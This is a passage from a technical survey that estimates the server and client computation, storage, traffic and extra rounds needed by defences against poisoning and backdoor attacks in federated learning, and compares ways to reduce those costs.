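| Client computation | mainly honest clients, since attackers may skip the work | filtering data, producing proofs |
| Communication | clients and operator | extra messages, larger uploads |
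| Storage | the operator | keeping past updates |
| Extra rounds | everyone | rejecting honest clients |

### How the work grows

Let $K$ be the number of clients in a round, $d$ the number of parameters in the model and $m$ the number of reference examples. A forward pass means running the model on one example.

| Check | Server's work per round | Twice as many clients, from 10 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
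| Similarity to one reference update | $K \cdot d$ | 2 times the work |
| Comparison of every pair of updates | $K^2 \cdot d$ | about 4 times |
| Testing each update on reference data | $K \cdot m$ forward passes | 2 times |
| Exact Shapley values | $2^K \cdot m$ forward passes | 1,024 times |

Plain averaging of $K$ client updates with $d$ parameters each also takes about $K \cdot d$ steps. *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* (2026) points out that the server needs this many steps just to read the updates. A similarity score like those in FLTrust and FLARE therefore multiplies the computation for averaging by a modest constant, however large the model is. Comparing every pair of clients takes little computation for ten clients, which form 45 pairs, but far more for 1,000 clients, which form 499,500.

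Checks that run forward passes need much more computation than checks that compare updates. The small network in *VARS-FL* has 16,463 parameters and needs 16,224 multiplications per example, about one for each parameter. In such a network, comparing two updates takes about as much arithmetic as running the model on two or three examples. Image models use the same parameters many times across a picture, so their forward passes need even more computation relative to comparing updates.

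### Ten clients with 500 images each

Suppose ten clients each train on 500 images for five epochs (passes over the data), so each client processes 2,500 images. Training on an image takes a forward pass and then a backward pass, which computes how to change the parameters and takes about as much computation as two forward passes. Each client therefore does the equivalent of 7,500 forward passes, and the whole round takes 75,000.

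| Task | Forward passes | Compared with the round's training |
|---|---|---|
| Training by all ten clients | 75,000 | 1 |
| Testing each update on 100 images | 1,000 | 1.3% |
| Testing each update on 10,000 images | 100,000 | 1.33 times |
| Exact Shapley values on 100 images | 102,400 | 1.37 times |
| Exact Shapley values on 10,000 images | 10,240,000 | about 137 times |

Testing the shared model as a baseline adds one more run over the reference images. Comparing every pair of updates takes less than 0.1% of the computation used for training.

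The clients train at the same time on their own machines, while the server runs all the tests. With 10,000 images, the server does about 13 times as much work as any single client, so it needs faster hardware to avoid delaying the next round.

Checks run on the client take less computation in this example. A client that measures the shared model's loss on its own 500 images before training adds 500 forward passes, or 6.7%. If it then skips training, it saves the 7,500 passes that training would have taken.

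Judging by the figures in *VARS-FL*, its server tests seem to take more computation than the clients' training, although the paper describes them as modest by comparison. Its clients held 3,250 examples on average and trained for three epochs, so training ten of them took the equivalent of about 292,500 forward passes. Testing their models on 110,407 reference examples took about 1.1 million, 3.8 times as many. Because the model is tiny, the tests still needed only about 18 billion multiplications per round, which a modern graphics processor can do in well under a second.

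The tests also reduced the number of training rounds. In the only run where random selection also reached 80% accuracy, the tests cut the clients' training by about 36% but roughly tripled the total work of clients and server. That may be worthwhile if the clients are battery-powered sensors and the server is in a data centre.

### Running times on the server

Younesi and colleagues found that aggregation with FLARE took 37.2 seconds over 200 rounds on CIFAR-10 without an attack, or 0.19 seconds per round. They used ten clients per round and a model with 11.2 million parameters, on a machine with a 24-core Intel Xeon processor and four Nvidia RTX 2070 graphics cards. They write that the scoring adds little to standard aggregation, but did not report how long standard aggregation took.

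Ten updates of this size take up about 450 megabytes, and such a machine can probably average them in a few hundredths of a second. FLARE could therefore take several times as long as plain averaging and still add almost no time to a round.

Aggregation time grew more slowly than $K \cdot d$. The CIFAR-10 model had 26 times as many parameters as the MNIST model, but aggregation took only 3.3 times as long. With small models, fixed overhead, such as starting each calculation, probably accounts for most of the time.

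*TriGuard-FL* does include plain averaging in its comparison, which used Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada graphics cards and simulated clients:

| Method | Time | Graphics memory |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no check | about 300 s | 3.8 GB |
| FedAdam, no check | about 380 s | 4.5 GB |
| FedAdagrad, no check | about 620 s | 4.7 GB |
| Krum | about 500 s | 6.9 GB |
| *TriGuard-FL* | about 600 s | 4.3 GB |
| FLTrust | about 650 s | 8.4 GB |

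These times include training, and the differences between them may have more to do with the software than with the checks. Krum took 67% longer than FedAvg, and FLTrust took more than twice as long as FedAvg. But the times for FedAdam and FedAdagrad are 240 seconds apart, even though neither checks clients and they do nearly the same arithmetic, differing only in how the server adjusts its steps. Krum's extra 200 seconds are also hard to explain by its comparisons, since even 100 clients form only 4,950 pairs, which these cards could compare in about a second.

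*STAR-FL* (2026) found that the trimmed mean was the slowest method it timed, because the server must sort the clients' values for every parameter. Its own method, which looks for unusual patterns across clients and over time, took about 44 minutes for a CIFAR-10 training run and was 10–15% faster than the trimmed mean. FoolsGold used the most graphics memory because it checks each client's history.

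### Storing client histories

The amount of data the server must store depends on what a check keeps from earlier rounds. Khan and colleagues needed about 200 gigabytes to save the clients' updates from 1,000 rounds on MNIST. They saved the updates for FedRecover, which repairs a poisoned model by estimating what honest clients would have sent in each past round.

With 100 clients, 200 gigabytes works out at about 2 megabytes per update. For the same clients and rounds, other kinds of history would need much less:

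| What the server keeps | Storage |
|---|---|
| One reputation score per client | under 1 KB |
| The last five scores per client, as in *VARS-FL* | about 2 KB |
| One average or total update per client, as in FLARE and FoolsGold | 200 MB |
| All updates from the last ten rounds | 2 GB |
| All updates from all rounds | 200 GB |

Any defence that needs past updates requires storage for them, as Khan and colleagues write, but the amount varies greatly. FLDetector, for example, needs updates from only the last few rounds.

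Memory use grows quickly with the size of the model and the number of clients. FLARE's consistency score needs an average update for each client. For a model with 11.2 million parameters, each average takes up about 45 megabytes, so 100 clients need 4.5 gigabytes and a million phones need 45 terabytes. Younesi and colleagues leave these averages out of their estimate of memory use. They include a table with $d^2$ entries, where $d$ is the number of parameters. They call the table manageable, but it would take up about 500 terabytes for this model. Their actual method stores only one spread value per parameter, so it doesn't need the table.

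A stored history of client updates may not be worth keeping. In one comparison by Khan and colleagues, FedRecover, which uses such a history, reached about 76% accuracy when the clients recomputed a fifth of their updates. Retraining from scratch with only the honest clients reached about 80% with the same amount of client communication and without stored updates.

### Network traffic

*STAR-FL* counts one download and one upload per client in every round, which puts the total traffic of ordinary federated learning at

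$$2 \cdot s \cdot K \cdot R$$

where $s$ is the size of an update and $R$ the number of rounds. For FLARE's CIFAR-10 experiment, this comes to about 180 gigabytes. Checks that run entirely on the server add nothing to it.

Other checks need extra uploads. In *TriGuard-FL*, each client sends a statistical summary of its data along with its model update. The summary includes a table of how 512 features vary together, which has about 262,000 entries and is 1 megabyte, compared with 45 megabytes for the update. With a larger model that uses 2,048 features, the table grows to 17 megabytes.

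Without a central server, participants also have to exchange their scores. In the system by Jia and colleagues, each message carries 128 bytes of reputation scores. This added about 2.5 megabytes per node over 100 rounds, less than 0.3% of the traffic for exchanging models. Voting on each new model took about 12% longer because it needed one more exchange of messages. When nodes were spread across several cloud providers, a vote took 4.2 seconds, so the extra exchange accounted for about half a second of a 31.7-second round.

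These figures cover the exchange of scores but not the work of producing them. At least three evaluators test every update on separate parts of a set of 5,000 public images. If the parts together cover the whole set, testing 100 updates takes 500,000 forward passes. The clients' training takes about 337,500, because each client has only 225 images. The evaluators also need copies of the 45-megabyte updates, unless they already have them. In this system, other participants do this work instead of a server.

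### Checks on hidden updates

Hiding the updates makes even simple comparisons slow. *PRoVeFL* (2026) measured several filters on encrypted updates from 100 clients. Krum took more than 100 seconds on the server, and the trimmed mean took 161 seconds, up from 14 with 50 clients. Each client needed 0.18 seconds when two servers shared the work and 0.25 seconds when ten did, so the servers do almost all the extra computing.

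*Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) shows that the running time of private filters depends heavily on their design. With 64 clients and ResNet-18, a common image model with about 11 million parameters, earlier private versions of four filters had not finished after 30,000 seconds (more than eight hours). The new versions took 321–390 seconds to set up and 18–45 seconds to run. With 128 clients, the set-up required 77–154 gigabytes of traffic, compared with about 11.5 gigabytes for an ordinary round with the same model and number of clients.

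Zero-knowledge proofs shift more of the work to the clients. In Ma and colleagues' method for proving that an update is within a limit, each attempt by an honest client succeeds about 37% of the time, so the client needs 2.7 attempts on average. The client discards the failed attempts because publishing them could reveal something about its update, so the failures do not suggest cheating.

The server also has to verify the proofs. Lesaignoux and colleagues describe an extension of their system in which each of $N$ clients proves that its input is within bounds. The verifier's work grows with

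$$N\,(4d + 30\lambda + 13)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the level of security. For a model with 11.2 million parameters, this means about 45 million cryptographic operations per client, each far slower than an ordinary multiplication.

Proofs about a single result can be much faster. In *ZKP-FedEval* (2025), clients prove that the shared model's loss on their data is below a limit, but the proofs do not cover how the clients trained. With a small image model on MNIST, each client took 0.4–0.5 seconds to test the model and produce the proof, and the server took about 0.31 seconds to verify it. Verifying 1,000 proofs one after another would take about five minutes.

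### Proofs of training and attested hardware

Proving that training took place as agreed is still far slower. The Kaizen system mentioned earlier takes 15 minutes per training step, so a client in the worked example would need 12.5 hours per round with batches of 50 images.

*Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) describes a way for outsiders to verify that a model's training protected privacy. In its example, training a simple classifier to decide whether a handwritten digit is a zero took less than 20 seconds on an Nvidia RTX 2080 graphics card, but verification took hours. A simulated long-distance connection added 24% to the verification time and a local network added 3.4%, so computation took most of the time.

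The proofs may be small enough to send. Akgül and colleagues aim for less than 250 kilobytes per training step and less than 3 megabytes per epoch when they fine-tune language models. These are targets, not measurements. If a client met them in the worked example, its proofs would total less than 15 megabytes per round.

Attested hardware is much faster than full proofs, and VerifiableFL's slowdown was less than 12%. The main difficulty is getting suitable machines. *TriGuard-FL* argues that the special hardware and high set-up cost often make this approach impractical for large or varied groups of clients. A consortium of ten hospitals could rent suitable cloud servers, but an operator whose clients are millions of phones cannot replace them all.

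### Extra rounds after false positives

When the server rejects an honest client, the client has already downloaded the model, trained it and uploaded an update. If the server rejects a share $e$ of honest updates, it needs

$$\frac{1}{1-e}$$

times as many rounds to collect the same number of them. In tests by Bouchiha and Blanc, Multi-Krum rejected about 25% of honest clients under two backdoor attacks, which would mean 33% more rounds. FLAME, which keeps the largest group of similar updates, rejected about 40%, which would mean 67% more.

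The true delay is usually smaller, because a model may learn almost as much from 10 similar updates as from 13. Bouchiha and Blanc tested this with three attackers by having Multi-Krum keep 10 updates instead of 13. The share of honest clients it rejected rose from 33% to 49%, but accuracy stayed at about 89%.

*FL-OA* (2026), which leaves the checking to an outside auditor, had a similar result with no attackers and very uneven data. The auditor removed some honest clients whose updates deviated from the rest. *FL-OA* reports in its text that removing them clearly improved the model, but one of its tables shows almost no difference on CIFAR-10, with 79.5% accuracy with the check and 79.6% without it.

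The formula and these results assume that other clients can make up for the rejected ones. If the server rejects the hospital with unusual patients in every round, extra rounds will not help, because its data never affects the model. The harm falls on that hospital's patients, and average accuracy may hardly change.

Reputation can also save rounds by keeping unreliable clients out. Jia and colleagues ran a test in which a fifth of the available nodes had a 40% chance of sending incorrect updates. A round counted as successful if it finished on time, passed the vote and did not make the model worse. About 72% of rounds succeeded with random selection, 83% when the system chose nodes by their hardware and 92% when it also used reputation. At those rates, 100 successful rounds would take about 139, 120 and 109 attempts.

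### What a simulation on one machine leaves out

Most of these times come from simulations in which the clients share one computer or a few graphics cards, so sending an update means copying it within the machine. A phone uploading at 10 megabits per second would need 36 seconds to send FLARE's 45-megabyte update, far longer than the 0.19 seconds of aggregation.

Distance between nodes alone can slow a round. Jia and colleagues measured 18.4 seconds per round when all nodes used the same cloud provider and 31.7 seconds when the nodes were spread across several.

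Slow devices also add time, because the server often has to wait for the last client. If each of ten clients has a 10% chance of being ten times slower than usual, about 65% of rounds will include at least one slow client. *Federated Learning in the Wild* (2025) compared methods for detecting cyberattacks and found that coordination, communication and synchronisation accounted for most of the 4,500–5,500 seconds of running time. One method, FedSBS, also tested the shared model on every client's data, but this made it only slightly slower than FedAvg.

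Simulations can therefore exaggerate how much a check on the server slows training. A check that takes one second adds 50% to a simulated round of two seconds but less than 2% to a real round of one minute. But simulations understate the delay from extra exchanges with clients, which take almost no time when simulated. In a real deployment, the server has to wait for the slowest phone at each exchange, and more phones may disconnect. If 5% of them dropped out at every exchange, only 86% would remain after three.

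A simulation can also hide whether the clients or the server would do the extra work. *TriGuard-FL* took about 300 seconds longer than FedAvg, with clients and server sharing the same hardware. If 100 clients split that work, each would spend about three seconds on it, but if the server did it all, every client might have to wait five minutes.

### Testing fewer clients

The server can save work by testing only some clients in each round, as Gauntlet's validators did. In the worked example, suppose the server tests updates on 10,000 images and catches 80% of the bad updates it tests. If it chooses the clients at random, the savings and the losses are:

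| Clients tested per round | Cost compared with training | Chance of catching one bad update | Chance of catching an attacker within ten bad rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 133% | 80% | almost 100% |
| 5 | 67% | 40% | 99% |
| 2 | 27% | 16% | 83% |
| 1 | 13% | 8% | 57% |

Testing two clients per round works fairly well for hospitals that take part in every round, but badly for phones that take part only once. It is also risky if one oversized update can plant a backdoor before the server tests the client. Limiting update size prevents that and takes only about $K \cdot d$ operations, so the server can apply the limit to every client and run the slower tests on only a few.

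Another option is to test all ten clients, but only every tenth round. This also takes 13% as much work as the training, on average. An attacker who misbehaves in every round has an 80% chance of being caught at the next test, but may already have done damage for nine rounds. An attacker who knows the schedule can behave well in the rounds with tests. Choosing the test rounds at random prevents this, but lowers the chance of catching a persistent attacker within ten rounds to 57%.

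The server could also test only the combined model in each round, which would take 13% as much compute as training, and test individual updates when accuracy drops. This would miss backdoors and other attacks that don't lower overall accuracy.

### Smaller reference sets

Using 100 reference images instead of 10,000 cuts the computation by 99% but makes the results less reliable. Suppose a harmful update causes new errors on 3% of images and corrects errors on 1%, so accuracy falls by two percentage points. With 100 images, there is about a 22% chance that the measured accuracy will not fall. An update with these percentages reversed raises accuracy by two points, but has about a 9% chance of appearing to lower it. With 10,000 images, both mistakes are extremely unlikely.

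A small random set of test images is most likely to miss rare cases. If a backdoor affects one image in 1,000, a random set of 100 images has about a 90% chance of containing none of the affected images. If 1% of patients are unusual, the set has a 37% chance of including none of them. The operator can reduce the risk of missing unusual patients by deliberately including them, but cannot deliberately include images affected by an unknown backdoor.

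In the *VARS-FL* experiment described earlier, the smaller reference set of 2,250 examples would have reduced the computation needed for testing from 3.8 times to about 8% of that used for the clients' training, but it would also have lowered precision. A random sample of the same size might have done worse, because this set contained equal numbers of each type of traffic.

A reference set also has to resemble the clients' data, and adding more examples of the same kind would not fix a mismatch. *FL-OA* tested FLTrust on CIFAR-10 with 10% of clients sending random noise. Accuracy fell by about five percentage points with IID data and by 22 points with very uneven data. The paper attributes the drop to the mismatch between the reference data and the clients' data.

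### Comparing fewer numbers

The server can make pairwise comparisons cheaper by shrinking the updates first. *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* uses random combinations of the parameters to compress each update from $d$ numbers to $k$, which reduces Krum's work from $K^2 d$ to about

$$K d + K^2 k$$

With 1,000 clients, 11.2 million parameters and $k = 1{,}000$, the server does roughly 900 times less work. The distances between compressed updates are typically within a few per cent of the true distances, which is accurate enough to find large outliers but could miss an attack that stays just outside the normal range.

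*FL-OA* instead audits only the parameters it ranks as most important. With half the clients sending random noise and very uneven data, accuracy on CIFAR-100 (a dataset of small images in 100 classes) was 39.4% when the audit covered 30% of the parameters and 35.6% when it covered all of them. Skipping the unimportant parameters probably excluded harmless differences between honest clients. The attackers in this test did not try to exploit the shortcut, but an attacker who knew how the system chose the parameters could try to hide changes in the other 70%.

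The server can also estimate Shapley values by adding the clients in a few random orders and averaging each client's gains, instead of testing every possible group. Ten random orders of ten clients require testing about 100 models instead of 1,024. With 10,000 reference images, this still takes about 13 times as much computation as the round's training. With 100 images, it takes only 13% as much, but each client's value is then based on ten noisy measurements, so the server might mistake a useful client for a harmful one.
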